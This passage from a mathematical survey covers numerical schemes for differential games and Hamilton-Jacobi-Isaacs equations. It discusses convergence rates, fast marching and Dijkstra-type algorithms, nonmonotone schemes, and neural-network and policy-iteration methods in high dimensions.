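In the 1990s, Martino Bardi, Maurizio Falcone and Pierpaolo Soravia developed such schemes for pursuit games. With the transformed capture time u = 1 − exp(−V), the update outside the target is

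u_new(x) = max over b of min over a of { 1 − exp(−h) + exp(−h)u_old(x + hf) },

with u = 0 on the target. Every sweep over the grid multiplies the largest error, relative to the scheme's own solution, by at most exp(−h). The iteration therefore converges from any initial guess. With h = 0.01, this bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction after 461 sweeps.

The computed value can also be used to reconstruct approximately optimal feedback controls and trajectories. Falcone (2006) does this in *Numerical methods for differential games based on partial differential equations* and tests the method on several classical pursuit games.

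### Computing each value only once

Repeated sweeps waste work on nodes far from the target, whose values cannot settle until those of closer nodes have. Edsger Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm avoids this by fixing the values in increasing order. It starts at the target and repeatedly accepts the node with the smallest tentative value. Later steps cannot lower this value, since any other route goes through a node that is at least as far away. The running time is of order e + v log v for v nodes and e edges. Fast marching methods use the same idea for equations on a grid.

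In *A Fast Marching Method for Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Cristiani and Falcone (2007) note that the main assumption of fast marching is a convex Hamiltonian, and they propose an extension to games. In a game, a good move towards the target is not enough, because the opponent may prevent it. Interpolation causes a further difficulty because the point x + hf may lie between a node with a lower value than x and one with a higher value, and the method has not yet fixed the higher value.

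In *A Dijkstra-type algorithm for dynamic games*, Bardi and Maldonado López remove the second difficulty by letting every pair of actions lead from one node exactly onto another. To handle the opponent, they consider a node only once player a can answer every action of player b with a move to an accepted node. The algorithm then computes the max-min over these moves, accepts the nodes with the smallest result and repeats.

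For example, let the test game end at 0, with nodes at multiples of h, a in {−1, 0, 1} and b in {−1, 1}. Each step takes time h. From h, player a can reach 0 in one step whatever player b does, so the algorithm accepts h and −h first. From 3h, he can reach 0 in one step if b = −1, but if b = 1 he can get no closer than 2h. The algorithm therefore cannot accept 3h until it has accepted 2h. The value at 3h is then 3h, which is the correct capture time.

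Bardi and Maldonado López proved that, if all running costs are positive and there is no discount, every accepted value is exactly the lower value of the discrete game. The algorithm ends after at most as many rounds as there are nodes outside the target, and it finds all nodes from which player a can force arrival at the target. To see why the values are correct, suppose that the node with the smallest tentative value had a lower true value. An optimal path from it would take more than one step to reach the accepted set. The last node before that set would have an even lower value, because every step adds a positive cost. But the algorithm would already have computed that value, so the first node's tentative value could not have been the smallest.

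With a discount, player a might prefer to incur small running costs forever instead of going to the target. To rule this out, the theorem needs a further condition, which pursuit games satisfy. If the costs are constant, as in a pursuit game, the algorithm computes each value only once. Otherwise it may revise tentative values before accepting them.

Bardi and Maldonado López also prove that, under suitable conditions, the discrete values converge to the value of the differential game when the grid fits the dynamics in this way. Requiring this fit strongly restricts the grid, and they leave an efficient implementation and the analysis of its running time to future work. They also recall a game with simultaneous random moves whose data are all rational but whose value is irrational, so an algorithm that uses finitely many arithmetic operations cannot compute it exactly.

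### Schemes that are not monotone

Monotone schemes have limited accuracy, even where the value is smooth. Filtered schemes can improve accuracy by combining an accurate scheme with a monotone one and limiting the difference between them to an amount that vanishes as the grid becomes finer. Froese and Oberman (2013), in *Convergent filtered schemes for the Monge-Ampère partial differential equation*, prove that these schemes converge and obtain arbitrarily high order for sufficiently smooth solutions. This is consistent with Barles and Souganidis's remark that a small failure of monotonicity does not prevent convergence.

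Basti and Camilli (2026), in *Convergence of Nonmonotone Schemes to Viscosity Solutions via Local Comparison*, allow larger failures of monotonicity. The convergence proof compares V_h only with smooth test functions near a point of contact, so they require the scheme to preserve order only there. The scheme is written as an expression that equals 0 when its solution is inserted. Their condition applies when, on a small patch of the grid, this solution exceeds a test function somewhere inside but not on the surrounding nodes. It requires that inserting the test function, possibly raised slightly, give a result no greater than 0 at some node of the patch. Consistency then gives the subsolution inequality in the limit, and a mirrored condition gives the supersolution inequality. Together with stability, consistency, comparison and control of the boundary values, this local condition implies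 convergence.

Their application to games is a stochastic game on the interval from 0 to 1, with a discount and fixed exit costs. The noise must have a minimum strength everywhere. At every second node, the scheme approximates −u'' by

(U_{i−2} − 8U_{i−1} + 14U_i − 8U_{i+1} + U_{i+2})/(4h²),

where h is now the grid spacing. In a monotone scheme all the neighbours would have negative coefficients here, but the two outer ones are positive, and this defect does not disappear as h shrinks. The equations at the other nodes use the ordinary three-point formula. Without drift and for small h, they make each of these values nearly the average of its two neighbours, apart from the cost terms. Substituting this into the five-point formula changes the coefficients of the outer nodes, in units of 1/h², from ¼ to ¼ − 1 = −¾. The remaining system therefore preserves order.

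This still works with drift if h² + 6hB < 6a₀, where B bounds the drift and a₀ is the smallest coefficient of −u''. If comparison also holds for the equation, the scheme has exactly one solution on each grid, and these solutions converge uniformly to the viscosity solution.

Basti and Camilli tested the scheme on a game with two actions per player and the exact solution 0.3 − 0.5x + sin(2πx). The largest error fell from 4.73 × 10⁻³ with 16 grid intervals to 4.76 × 10⁻⁶ with 512. On the finer grids, halving the spacing divided the error by about four. Each of the four action pairs was optimal on at least a tenth of the interval. Exchanging max and min changed the result at 18.98% of the nodes on the finest grid, so the test involves a real conflict between the players. But the solution is smooth by construction, so the test does not measure accuracy at kinks.

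For equations without noise, Basti and Camilli apply their criterion to a high-order semi-Lagrangian scheme in one dimension, with a Hamiltonian that is uniformly convex in their sign convention. Their proof relies on the computed values being semiconcave, and they may not be when there is a second player.

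## How fast do the approximations converge?

A convergence theorem doesn't tell us how small the steps have to be. For first-order equations with Lipschitz data, the basic bound is almost as old as viscosity solutions. If h is the length of the step, the error is at most K√h, where K does not depend on h. Crandall and Lions proved this for monotone finite-difference schemes. Souganidis proved it for every update S_h that meets the conditions of his convergence theorem with a sharper form of consistency:

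|(S_hφ − φ)/h − H(Dφ)| ≤ C(1 + |Dφ| + |D²φ|)h for smooth φ.

By Taylor's theorem, the max-min update of a discrete game satisfies this condition, so the bound applies to Fleming's lower and upper values. The bound also means that we may need four times as many steps to halve the error.

### Where the square root comes from

On a smooth function, the update is accurate to order h. But the value V has kinks, where D²V does not exist, so we cannot insert V itself into the update. The proof uses a smooth penalty instead, as the uniqueness proof does.

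Suppose that H depends only on p, and let V_h be the result of the repeated updates. For some ε > 0 and σ > 0, maximise

V_h(t,x) − V(s,y) − (|x − y|² + |t − s|²)/(2ε) − σ(T − t)

over the step times t, all times s, and all states x and y. (Small extra terms again ensure that a maximum exists.)

Moving (s,y) to (t,x) removes the penalty but cannot increase the expression, so the penalty is at most V(t,x) − V(s,y). Since V is Lipschitz, the two points are at most of order ε apart, so the slopes p = (x − y)/ε and q = (t − s)/ε stay bounded.

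**The scheme gives one inequality.** Hold (s,y) fixed and let φ be the penalty plus σ(T − t). Then V_h − φ is largest at (t,x). If t < T, we can replace V_h by φ inside the update, as in the convergence proof, and get φ(t,x) ≤ S_h[φ(t + h,·)](x). The second derivatives of φ are of order 1/ε, so the update errs by at most order h²/ε. Dividing by h gives

σ ≤ q + H(p) + C₁h/ε.

The equation gives the other inequality. With (t,x) fixed and s < T, the negative of the penalty, plus a constant, touches V from below at (s,y) with time derivative q and gradient p. Since V is a supersolution, q + H(p) ≤ 0.

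Together the inequalities give σ ≤ C₁h/ε. If we choose σ slightly larger than this, the maximum must occur where t = T or s = T. One of the two functions then equals g, and the other is within order ε of it, so the maximum is at most C₂ε. Setting s = t and y = x shows that everywhere

V_h − V ≤ C₂ε + C₁Th/ε.

A small ε keeps the two points close together, while a large ε keeps the penalty flat enough for the scheme to approximate it accurately. The best choice is ε of order √h, which makes both terms of order √h. Exchanging the roles of V and V_h gives the bound in the other direction. Calder gives a short version of this proof for a time-independent equation, with the penalty |x − y|²/√h.

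The rate is lower if the terminal payoff g is rougher. Suppose that there is no running cost and that g is only Hölder continuous, with exponent α. A Lipschitz function with constant of order δ^(α−1) approximates g to within order δ^α. Replacing g by this function changes V and V_h by at most order δ^α, so the total error is at most of order δ^α + δ^(α−1)√h. Taking δ = √h gives a bound of order h^(α/2).

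### Two examples that attain it

A game in the plane shows that time steps alone can cost this much, even when the game has a value. Let

x' = ba,

where player a chooses a unit vector a and player b chooses a number b in [−1, 1]. The payoff is |x(T)|. Player a thus picks the line along which the state moves, and player b picks the direction and speed along that line. In the one-move game, player a can make the velocity perpendicular to p, and player b can stop the state. So Isaacs' condition holds with H = 0, and V = |x|.

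Now divide time into steps and let player a announce first. He does best to choose a line perpendicular to x, because along any other line player b could go further away from 0. But the state then moves along a tangent for a whole step, and |x|² grows by h². After τ/h steps, the upper value is

√(|x|² + τh).

At x = 0 and τ = 1, the error is 0.1 for h = 0.01 and 0.05 for h = 0.0025. If player b announces first, the error at x = 0 is only h.

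A spatial grid can produce an error of the same order without any players. Let the state drift left at speed 1 and let the payoff again be |x(T)|, now on the line. The value is V = |x − τ|, whose kink lies at x = τ. On a grid with spacing Δx and time steps λΔx, where 0 < λ ≤ 1, the upwind scheme is

V_j,new = (1 − λ)V_j + λV_{j−1}.

Each update is the average over a random move: with probability λ the state jumps one node to the left, and otherwise it stays. After n steps, the scheme has averaged the payoff over a binomial walk. The walk has the right mean displacement, nλΔx = τ, but its standard deviation is √((1 − λ)τΔx). For a start at the kink, the true payoff is 0, while the scheme gives the average distance of the walk from its mean. For small Δx this is about

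√(2(1 − λ)τΔx/π).

With λ = ½ and τ = 1, the error is 0.056 for Δx = 0.01 and 0.028 for Δx = 0.0025. With λ = 1 the walk is no longer random and the scheme is exact.

The walk has the same variance as Brownian shocks √(2ε) dB with ε = (1 − λ)Δx/2. Substituting this ε into 2√(ετ/π), the small-noise error for the payoff |x| when H = 0, gives the same formula. In both cases the error is large because nothing carries the state away from the kink.

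In games, optimal play carries the state away from many kinks. For the test game x' = 2a + b with payoff −x², the Lax–Friedrichs scheme with Δt = ½Δx averages over a random walk that moves outwards with probability ¾ and inwards with probability ¼. The walk soon leaves the ridge at x = 0 for good, so the error there is still of order Δx despite the kink. It is about 3τΔx, or 0.03 for Δx = 0.01 and τ = 1.

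Calder notes that numerical experiments commonly show errors of order h even for solutions with kinks, and that no theory fully explains why. He also proves that a smooth monotone scheme for a first-order equation can't do better than order h, except in trivial cases where H does not depend on p. This is because, even for smooth functions, monotonicity prevents the second-derivative terms in the scheme's error from cancelling.

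### Order h when the controls separate

One class of games does have a proof of order h for the time step, with no assumption about kinks. Bokanowski and Warin (2024), in *Representation results and error estimates for differential games*, assume that

f(x,a,b) = f₁(x,a) + f₂(x,b),

with f₁ and f₂ Lipschitz, compact control sets and a Lipschitz terminal payoff. They also assume that the sets of velocities f₁(x,A) and f₂(x,B) are convex for every x. Then the lower value with steps of length h satisfies

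|V − V_h| ≤ C(1 + |x|)h.

The payoff can also be the larger of the terminal cost and the maximum cost along the trajectory, which is useful for problems with obstacles. If a running cost separates in the same way, we can treat it as an extra coordinate of the state, but the convexity condition then applies to the pairs of velocity and cost.

Pursuit games have separated dynamics, since each player controls only their own motion. The test game also qualifies, because its velocity sets are the intervals [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Its lower value at x = 0 for the payoff −x² is −(τ + h)², so the error is 2τh + h², which is of order h, consistent with the theorem. This payoff is not Lipschitz, but we can change it outside the region that play can reach. The theorem does not apply to the planar game x' = ba, because the controls multiply.

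The proof compares trajectories and does not use viscosity solutions. Player a starts with a good strategy α for the continuous-time game. When player b announces an action for one step, player a works out how α would reply to it during the step. These replies may vary, but the average of their velocities f₁ lies in the convex set f₁(x,A), so some single action a_k produces it. The state moves by at most Ch during the step, so holding a_k instead of varying the reply changes the endpoint only by order h². Over T/h steps, these errors add up to order h. Player a can therefore do almost as well in the discrete game, and V_h ≤ V + Ch.

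The other direction starts from a strategy for the discrete game, and now player b's control may vary within a step. Because f₂(x,B) is convex, a single action b_k again produces the same average velocity. This argument requires separation, because otherwise b_k would depend on player a's reply, which itself depends on b_k.

Bokanowski and Warin's proof has a gap. They let player a answer b_k during the same step, but b_k depends on what player b does until the end of that step, so the resulting strategy is anticipative. We can repair this by letting player a answer one step late. Since the two velocities add, the delay only shifts player a's contribution by one step, which changes the state by order h. The theorem still holds.

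### The error from the grid

A semi-Lagrangian scheme also interpolates between nodes. Let V_h be the discrete-time value without a grid, and let W be the values the scheme computes at the nodes. The total error is at most |V − V_h| + |V_h − W|.

For the second part, the quadratic penalty works without any test functions. Suppose for simplicity that f and L do not depend on the state, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of g. We look for numbers E_k such that, after k steps,

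V_h(x) − W(y) ≤ E_k + |x − y|²/(2ε)

for every state x and every node y. At the start, g(x) − g(y) ≤ K|x − y|, so E₀ = K²ε/2 is enough.

In one step, any given pair of actions moves x and y by the same vector hf. The scheme then replaces y + hf by the surrounding nodes, with weights whose average position is y + hf. Let v be a bound on the weighted average of the squared distances from these nodes to y + hf. The average squared distance from the nodes to x + hf is then at most |x − y|² + v, so E_k grows by at most v/(2ε) in each step. The reverse difference, W − V_h, has the same bound. After τ/h steps, we set x = y and choose the best ε:

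|V_h − W| ≤ K√(τv/h).

For the upwind example, the time step is λΔx and v = λ(1 − λ)Δx², so the bound is √((1 − λ)τΔx). With λ = ½, τ = 1 and Δx = 0.01, the bound is 0.071 and the true error is 0.056.

In n dimensions, interpolating linearly in each coordinate gives v ≤ nΔx²/4, so the grid error is at most of order Δx/√h. If f and L are Lipschitz in the state, only the constants change. The combined bounds are therefore

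|V − W| ≤ C(√h + Δx/√h) in general, and

|V − W| ≤ C(h + Δx/√h) for the separated dynamics above.

In the general case, the best choice is h of order Δx, and the error is then at most of order √Δx. In the separated case, we should take longer steps, with h of order Δx^(2/3), and the error is then at most of order Δx^(2/3). For example, a spacing of 0.001 goes with a time step of about 0.01. Shorter steps would reduce the time error, but the scheme would interpolate more often. (Very short steps do no further harm to the order, because y + hf then lies close to a node. This makes v at most of order hΔx and the grid error at most of order √Δx.)

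### Large errors in small places

All these bounds are on the largest error at any point. In the upwind example, the error is of order √Δx only within a distance of order √Δx from the kink. Its integral over the line is exactly (1 − λ)τΔx, which is 0.005 for λ = ½, τ = 1 and Δx = 0.01.

Basti and Camilli (2025), in *Lᵖ Error Estimates for Numerical Approximation of Convex Hamilton–Jacobi Equations*, prove that this is typical for a single minimiser. They assume that H depends smoothly on p alone and is convex in their sign convention, and that the data are periodic, Lipschitz and semiconcave. For a class of monotone finite-difference schemes, the integral of the error is then at most of order Δx + Δt. Interpolating between this and the square-root bound gives the exponent ½ + 1/(2r) for the error in the Lʳ norm. They also treat semi-Lagrangian schemes for Hamiltonians with an added state-dependent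 term. Lin and Tadmor (2001), in *L1-Stability and error estimates for approximate Hamilton-Jacobi solutions*, used the same mechanism for vanishing viscosity and for schemes that alternate exact evolution with projection onto a grid.

The proof works because a semiconcave function has a bounded total amount of second derivative, even if much of it is concentrated at kinks. The scheme's local error at a point is about Δx times the second derivative there, so the integral of the error is of order Δx. A linear transport equation describes how these errors spread, and its solution stays bounded because the value and its approximation are both semiconcave. The value of a game can have convex kinks as well as concave ones, so this argument doesn't extend to games in general.

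Convexity may also improve the bound on the largest error. In *Optimal rate of convergence in the vanishing viscosity*, Chaintron and Daudin (2025) proved a bound of order ε|log ε| for small noise and uniformly convex H, although many had thought √ε was optimal.

### Why noise makes the proofs harder

When random noise acts on the state, the equation contains second derivatives, and the penalty argument no longer gives a rate directly. The scheme approximates a second derivative by comparing values at several nodes, and its error depends on the function's third and fourth derivatives. Ishii's lemma provides matrices that can replace the second derivatives in the limiting equation, but it doesn't provide a function smooth enough to insert into the scheme.

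The classical remedy is to find a smooth function that is close to V and nearly solves the equation. This function satisfies the scheme up to a small error, so the order property bounds its distance from V_h. For a single player, averaging V gives such a function. If the player minimises, H is concave in the derivatives of V, so the left side of −V_t − H = 0 is convex. Averaging V over small balls then gives a smooth subsolution, as in the test game, apart from corrections where the coefficients depend on the state.

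This gives a bound on one side. To bound the other side, one exchanges roles, averaging V_h and inserting the result into the equation. This works because the update for a minimiser, like H, is concave. Nicolai Krylov, and later Guy Barles and Espen Jakobsen, used this method to obtain the first general rates for Bellman equations with degenerate noise.

In an Isaacs equation, the min-max is neither convex nor concave, so averaging can destroy both the subsolution and the supersolution inequalities. Jakobsen (2002), in *Error bounds for monotone approximation schemes for non-convex degenerate elliptic equations*, proved error bounds despite this in one space dimension. He studied infinite-horizon discounted games whose coefficients are bounded and Lipschitz in the state, with a discount rate large enough to make the value Lipschitz. The players may control the noise, which may vanish.

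Instead of averaging, he adds noise, replacing σ by σ + √ε. This changes the value by at most order √ε. The variance is now positive for every pair of actions, so he can divide each expression inside the min-max by it. As in the proof under the Cordes condition, this does not change where the min-max is zero. In one dimension, it leaves u'' alone on one side:

u'' = a min-max of terms that contain only u and u'.

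From this equation, the second derivative is at most of order 1/ε and the third at most of order 1/ε². A finite-difference scheme with spacing h then errs by at most order h/ε², and the total error is at most of order

√ε + h/ε².

The best choice of noise level is ε = h^(2/5), which gives the rate h^(1/5) for a finite-difference scheme with this much noise added. For the max-min update with coin tosses, where h is now the time step, the scheme's error is of order √h/ε² and the rate is h^(1/10). This second result requires adding noise only in the proof, not to the scheme.

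These rates guarantee very little in practice, since dividing h by 100 reduces the first bound by a factor of only about 2.5 and the second by about 1.6. But the exponents probably reflect the proof more than the schemes. Jakobsen notes that for games without noise, his method gives only h^(1/3), although √h was already known. The smoothing step causes the loss, because adding noise changes the solution by order √ε, while averaging in the convex case changes it by only order ε and gives derivative bounds of the same size.

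For one player, the corresponding rates at the time were h^(1/2) for finite differences if σ does not depend on the state, h^(1/27) if it does, and h^(1/4) for max-min updates. Later work raised the finite-difference rate for convex equations to h^(1/2) even when the noise is degenerate, according to *Policy iteration for nonconvex viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equations* (2025).

### Rates in several dimensions

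In higher dimensions, dividing by the variance no longer isolates the second derivatives, because the players can change the shape of the covariance matrix as well as its size. Even for the equation Δu = f with f Lipschitz, the second derivatives of u need not be Lipschitz. If the players control the noise, u may not have continuous second derivatives, as the five-dimensional solution w shows. The first half of Jakobsen's argument still works, since Cecchin and Goffi bound the effect of added noise in any dimension, but the derivative bounds needed for the second half are missing.

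Several results get around this with stronger assumptions on the noise:

- *On error bounds for monotone approximation schemes for multi-dimensional Isaacs equations* treats finite-difference schemes for noise whose covariance does not depend on the state.
- Luis Caffarelli and Panagiotis Souganidis assumed that the noise acts in every direction with a fixed minimum strength and that the equation contains only second derivatives of u, apart from a given right side. They proved that the error is at most of order h^α for some α > 0. Krylov (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of finite-difference approximations for elliptic Isaacs equations*, extended this to Isaacs equations on smooth bounded domains that also contain u and its gradient.
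- If the state moves by random jumps, the equation compares values at separate points, as a scheme does. Doubling the variables then works again, and *On the rate of convergence for monotone numerical schemes* (2017) gives a rate that depends on the distribution of the jumps.

Caffarelli and Souganidis's exponent α is positive but not explicit, so a user cannot determine from the theorem how fine a grid to choose. The survey *Numerical analysis of strongly nonlinear PDEs* (2016) reported the same limitation for finite-element methods, and no known rate for semi-Lagrangian schemes for nonconvex second-order elliptic equations. Jakobsen's rate of h^(1/10) is for the time step alone, without a grid. The results are better for one player. Debrabant and Jakobsen's *Semi-Lagrangian Schemes for Linear and Fully Non-Linear Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* proves two error estimates for a broad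 family of semi-Lagrangian schemes, even with degenerate noise.

Explicit exponents have since appeared for a narrower class of nonconvex equations. *Policy iteration for nonconvex viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equations* considers equations in which the Hamiltonian may be nonconvex but the noise is given by a diffusion matrix Σ. If the noise has a minimum strength in every coordinate, the discrete solutions converge at the rate h^(α/2) for every α < 1, so almost √h. If the noise can vanish, the rate is

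h^(2α/(9+7α)),

which approaches h^(1/8) as α tends to 1.

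## Do the guarantees extend to many dimensions and to the players' strategies?

The error bounds for grid schemes hold in any number of dimensions, but the grids soon become too large to use. With 100 points per axis and one stored number per node, a grid in four dimensions has 10⁸ nodes and takes up 0.8 gigabytes, while a grid in six dimensions has 10¹² nodes and takes up 8 terabytes. The scheme must also solve a max-min problem at every node in every time step, and in six dimensions each trial pair of actions requires interpolation between 64 nodes. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Where the error falls only like √Δx, halving the error takes a grid four times as fine along each axis, which in six dimensions has 4,096 times as many nodes.

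Most recent methods replace the grid with a neural network, a function whose number of adjustable parameters need not grow exponentially with the dimension. Training adjusts these parameters step by step to reduce the loss, an average error over randomly drawn points. The provable guarantees depend on what the network represents and which loss it is trained to minimise.

### Networks that represent strategies

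Bokanowski and Warin use networks to represent the players' rules instead of the value. In a game with N time steps, a nonanticipative strategy for player a could depend on all of the opponent's actions so far. They prove that a rule αₖ(x,b), which depends only on the current state x and the opponent's current action b, does equally well. They also replace the separate min-max problem at each starting state with a single problem for the average payoff over a random start X. This replacement is exact because a rule can assign the best action to each state independently.

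Their global scheme trains the rules for all N steps together. Suppose that the networks are rich enough and that training comes close to solving the min-max problem. Then the computed value V̂ and the exact discrete-time value V_h satisfy

|E[V̂(X) − V_h(X)]| ≤ ε

for any chosen ε > 0. This is a weak form of convergence, since an overestimate at one start can cancel an underestimate at another. With a single minimiser there would be no cancellation. An imperfect control never costs less than the best one, so all errors have the same sign. In a game, player a's mistakes raise the payoff and player b's lower it.

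The local scheme trains one time step at a time, working backwards. It stores only the rules and finds later values by simulating the rest of the game. Bokanowski and Warin have no error estimate for it, because they cannot rely on errors of one sign. Even for the global scheme, the theorem assumes that training succeeds, and they note that stochastic gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the optimum.

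In a two-dimensional test with values between −0.5 and 0.5, increasing the number of time steps from two to sixteen reduced the global scheme's average error near the points where the value is zero from 0.030 to 0.0075, but raised the computing time from 83 to 809 seconds. Training was harder and needed more samples for a game that violates Isaacs' condition. The local scheme gave similar results but took longer.

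In their four-dimensional test, player a runs to a disc while avoiding a square obstacle and a slower opponent. They computed a reference solution on a grid with 51⁴ nodes, about 6.8 million. Their smaller networks for eight time steps have about 16,000 parameters in total. Training took about 34,000 seconds when the outer minimisation was over player a's strategies. When they reversed the order, smaller networks gave more precise results in 1,600 seconds.

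### A small residual with a wrong value

A more common method is to train a network u(t,x), called a physics-informed neural network, to satisfy the equation itself. The loss is the mean square of the residual −u_t − H(t,x,Du) at random points, plus a penalty for errors in the terminal or boundary values.

For games without noise, this loss can be tiny when the value is badly wrong. The false solution min(0, |x| − τ) of the test game x' = 2a + b with terminal payoff 0 has zero residual except on a few lines, which random points almost surely miss. A smooth network has to round off its valley, for example by replacing |x| with √(x² + ℓ²). Inside the valley the residual is then

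−1 + |x|/√(x² + ℓ²),

and the integral of its square over x is at most (4 − π)ℓ ≈ 0.86ℓ at each time. With ℓ = 0.01 this is less than 0.009, but at x = 0 with one unit of time left the function is wrong by 0.99. Training can reduce the loss further by making the false valley sharper.

A bound on the largest absolute residual would be much stronger. By the comparison principle, a smooth function with the right terminal data and an absolute residual of at most η everywhere is within ητ of the value. But a smooth function cannot always achieve a small η. With payoff −x² and τ = 1, the value is at most −1 everywhere, so u is at most −1 + η. Where u is highest in x, u_x = 0, so the residual is just −u_t. The maximum of u is 0 at the terminal time and can change by at most η from there, so it is at least −η. Together, these bounds give η ≥ ½, however large the network is.

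In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) tested whether training actually produces false solutions, using a pursuit game with a known value. The players move on a circle or on a flat torus of dimension two or four (a square or hypercube whose opposite faces are joined). The pursuer has speed 1.2 and the evader speed 1. The value is the capture time, capped at the time remaining. The researchers trained four kinds of network ten times on each space, for 120 runs in all.

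Networks that received the position only through sines and cosines converged to false solutions in all 30 runs. On the four-dimensional torus, their median loss was 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the median share of states with a value correct to within 5% was 16%. On the two-dimensional torus, another design had a slightly higher loss, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, but was correct at nearly all states. Two designs also received the shortest distance between the players. One found the right value in all 30 runs, and the other, which takes the lowest of the network's outputs for the different routes around the torus, found it in 27. Their success depended on knowing which geometric quantity determines the value, and researchers may not know this for a new game.

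The difficulty also arises when there is noise. The review *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) describes a class of Bellman equations for which a small mean-square residual does not guarantee a small error.

### Testing for false valleys

In relative coordinates, the pursuit game on the torus has the equation of a one-player problem, like the test game. Its value is therefore semiconcave, and Jimenez and colleagues use this to check a trained network u without knowing the true value. They compute

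u(y + h) − 2u(y) + u(y − h),

which must be at most a constant times |h|². At the false valley in the test game it is 2|h| for a step in x, which is far too large when h is small. In their experiments, the check detected the false solutions and some failures of another design. It is not available for games in general, because the true value of the planar game with payoff −x² + y² has a valley of its own.

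A more general remedy is to minimise the residual of a monotone scheme instead of the residual of the equation. *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks* (2024) proves that, for a suitable scheme, the unique minimiser of this loss approximates the viscosity solution. With Δt = Δx = h, the Lax–Friedrichs scheme for the test game sets the value at x to the smaller of the two values at x ± h one step later. Near x = 0, the false solution differs from this value by as much as 2h. Dividing the difference by h, squaring it and integrating over x gives a loss of 8h/3. Sharpening the valley can no longer make the loss vanish, because the scheme uses values from both sides of it.

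But the penalty still shrinks with h, and accuracy requires a small h. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (2026) finds that larger steps generally make the loss easier to minimise. In d dimensions, each sample requires only 2d + 1 network evaluations, so a fine step does not require a stored grid.

Jimenez and colleagues also describe a method by Golpashin and others that imposes the viscosity inequalities directly. One network represents the solution, and training searches for test functions that violate the inequalities.

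### Alternating between values and actions

Policy iteration keeps the max-min out of the loss. It starts with a fixed feedback rule for each player. The expected payoff under these rules solves a linear equation, because there is nothing left to optimise. The method then inserts the gradient of that solution into the one-move game at every point, takes the optimal actions there as the new rules, and repeats the process.

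Yang, Gim and Kim (2026), in *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration*, use a network for each linear equation and prove convergence under strong assumptions:

- The players do not control the noise, and its variance is at least some λ > 0 in every direction.
- The control sets are compact and convex, and L + p·f is strongly convex in player a's action and strongly concave in player b's. The one-move game then has a unique pair of optimal actions, which changes continuously with the gradient.
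- The data are bounded and Lipschitz, with some further smoothness and with costs that are square-integrable over the state space.

If each linear equation is solved exactly, the error after n rounds, measured by the square root of the integral of its square over the state, is at most C·2^(−n/2). Twenty more rounds reduce this bound by a factor of 1,024. If the networks solve the equations only approximately, the bound becomes

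C(rₙ + 2^(−n/2)),

where rₙ is the largest residual in any round so far, measured by the square root of the integral of its square over time and state.

Here a small residual does control the error, because noise increases the residual at sharp valleys. If we add the term −εu_xx to the test game's equation, a valley of width ℓ adds a term of order ε²/ℓ to the integral of the squared residual, so the network can no longer reduce the loss to zero by making ℓ smaller. But at ℓ = ε the loss is only of order ε, so a small loss controls the error less tightly as the noise decreases. Correspondingly, the constant C in the theorem grows like exp(cT/λ) as λ tends to 0.

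Yang and colleagues tested the method on a path-planning game with a moving obstacle and on games in which one leader influences several followers. They built the second family so that its value is a sum of three-dimensional values, which a grid can compute. The relative error at the start of the game, averaged over five runs, was 1.1% in three dimensions, 1.6% in five and 4.8% in eleven. Training a network directly on the Isaacs equation gave errors of 1.4%, 1.7% and 6.3%. The eleven-dimensional run took about 23 hours, compared with 47 minutes in three dimensions. Neither family satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because player b's action enters only linearly in both, so the errors indicate how well the method works in practice but do not test the proved rate.

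### When the noise misses some directions

*Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton–Jacobi equations* (Yang and Kim, 2026) extends the method to games in which the noise may vanish in some or all directions. Yang and Kim add an artificial viscosity ν and replace derivatives in the state with differences of network values at distance h. The scheme is monotone if ν is at least h times the largest speed along each axis and the time step is short enough. Their theorem bounds the final error by a weighted sum of the errors in each round, with geometrically smaller weights on older errors. It does not require strong convexity or unique optimal actions.

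For a fixed ν this bound still has a factor that grows exponentially as the total variance shrinks. A second bound has no such factor. If dₖ is the residual of the monotone scheme at time step k, the difference between the network and the scheme's exact solution is at most

the largest terminal error + Δt · Σₖ max |dₖ|.

The maximum is over all states, but the experiments measure the residual only at sampled points. The bound also does not include the scheme's own error.

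In a family of games with noise in every second direction, Yang and Kim compared their method with direct training on the Isaacs equation. Both had 180 seconds of training time:

| Dimension | Relative error, policy iteration | Relative error, direct training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54% | 0.80% |
| 10 | 1.01% | 1.43% |
| 20 | 1.81% | 3.43% |
| 50 | 15.2% | 18.8% |

With 900 seconds, the errors in 50 dimensions fell to 3.4% and 5.7%. These tests show that the computation is feasible in many dimensions, but they are favourable cases. Yang and Kim chose a smooth function, then set the running cost so that this function solved the equation. They also gave the networks two functions that appear in that solution. The results therefore provide little evidence about games whose value has unknown kinks.

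### Playing well with an approximate value

Even an accurate value may not be enough to find the players' optimal strategies. Bernhard points out that these strategies usually depend on the value's gradient, so computing them requires stronger convergence than uniform convergence of the value.

In the test game with payoff x, the value is x − τ. Suppose that a network produces

W = x − τ + 2δ sin(x/δ).

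The error is at most 2δ, but the slope of W is 1 + 2cos(x/δ), which is negative on a third of the line. There, player a pushes right when he should push left. If player b always pushes right, the state soon reaches a local minimum of W, where player a's rule drives it back from both sides. The state stays there, so the game ends near x instead of x − τ, and player a loses almost τ however small δ is.

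An error in the position of a kink can be much less harmful. With payoff −x², suppose the true ridge is at 0 but the approximation puts it at a small c > 0. From a start between 0 and c, the approximate gradient has the wrong sign, so player a runs left when he should run right. But the two plans are almost equally good there, and he loses at most 4cτ, about twice the largest error in the value.

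The ridge causes a different problem, even if the value is exact. Player a's optimal feedback is 1 for x > 0 and −1 for x < 0. A smooth symmetric approximation of the value has slope 0 at the ridge, so a player using it might rest there. If player b also rests, the closed-loop equation has one solution that stays at 0 and others that leave on either side. Staying gives the payoff 0 instead of −τ². Allowing averages of the velocities on the two sides does not help, because 0 is one of those averages.

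Discrete-time play removes this ambiguity. Player a chooses a side at 0 and holds his action for a time h, after which the state is at least h from the ridge. He can also avoid gradients altogether by looking one step ahead. Let V_h now be the upper value of the discrete game, in which player a announces first, and suppose that W is within ε of V_h at every state and step. Player a chooses the action that minimises

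max over b of { hL + W(t + h, x + hf) }.

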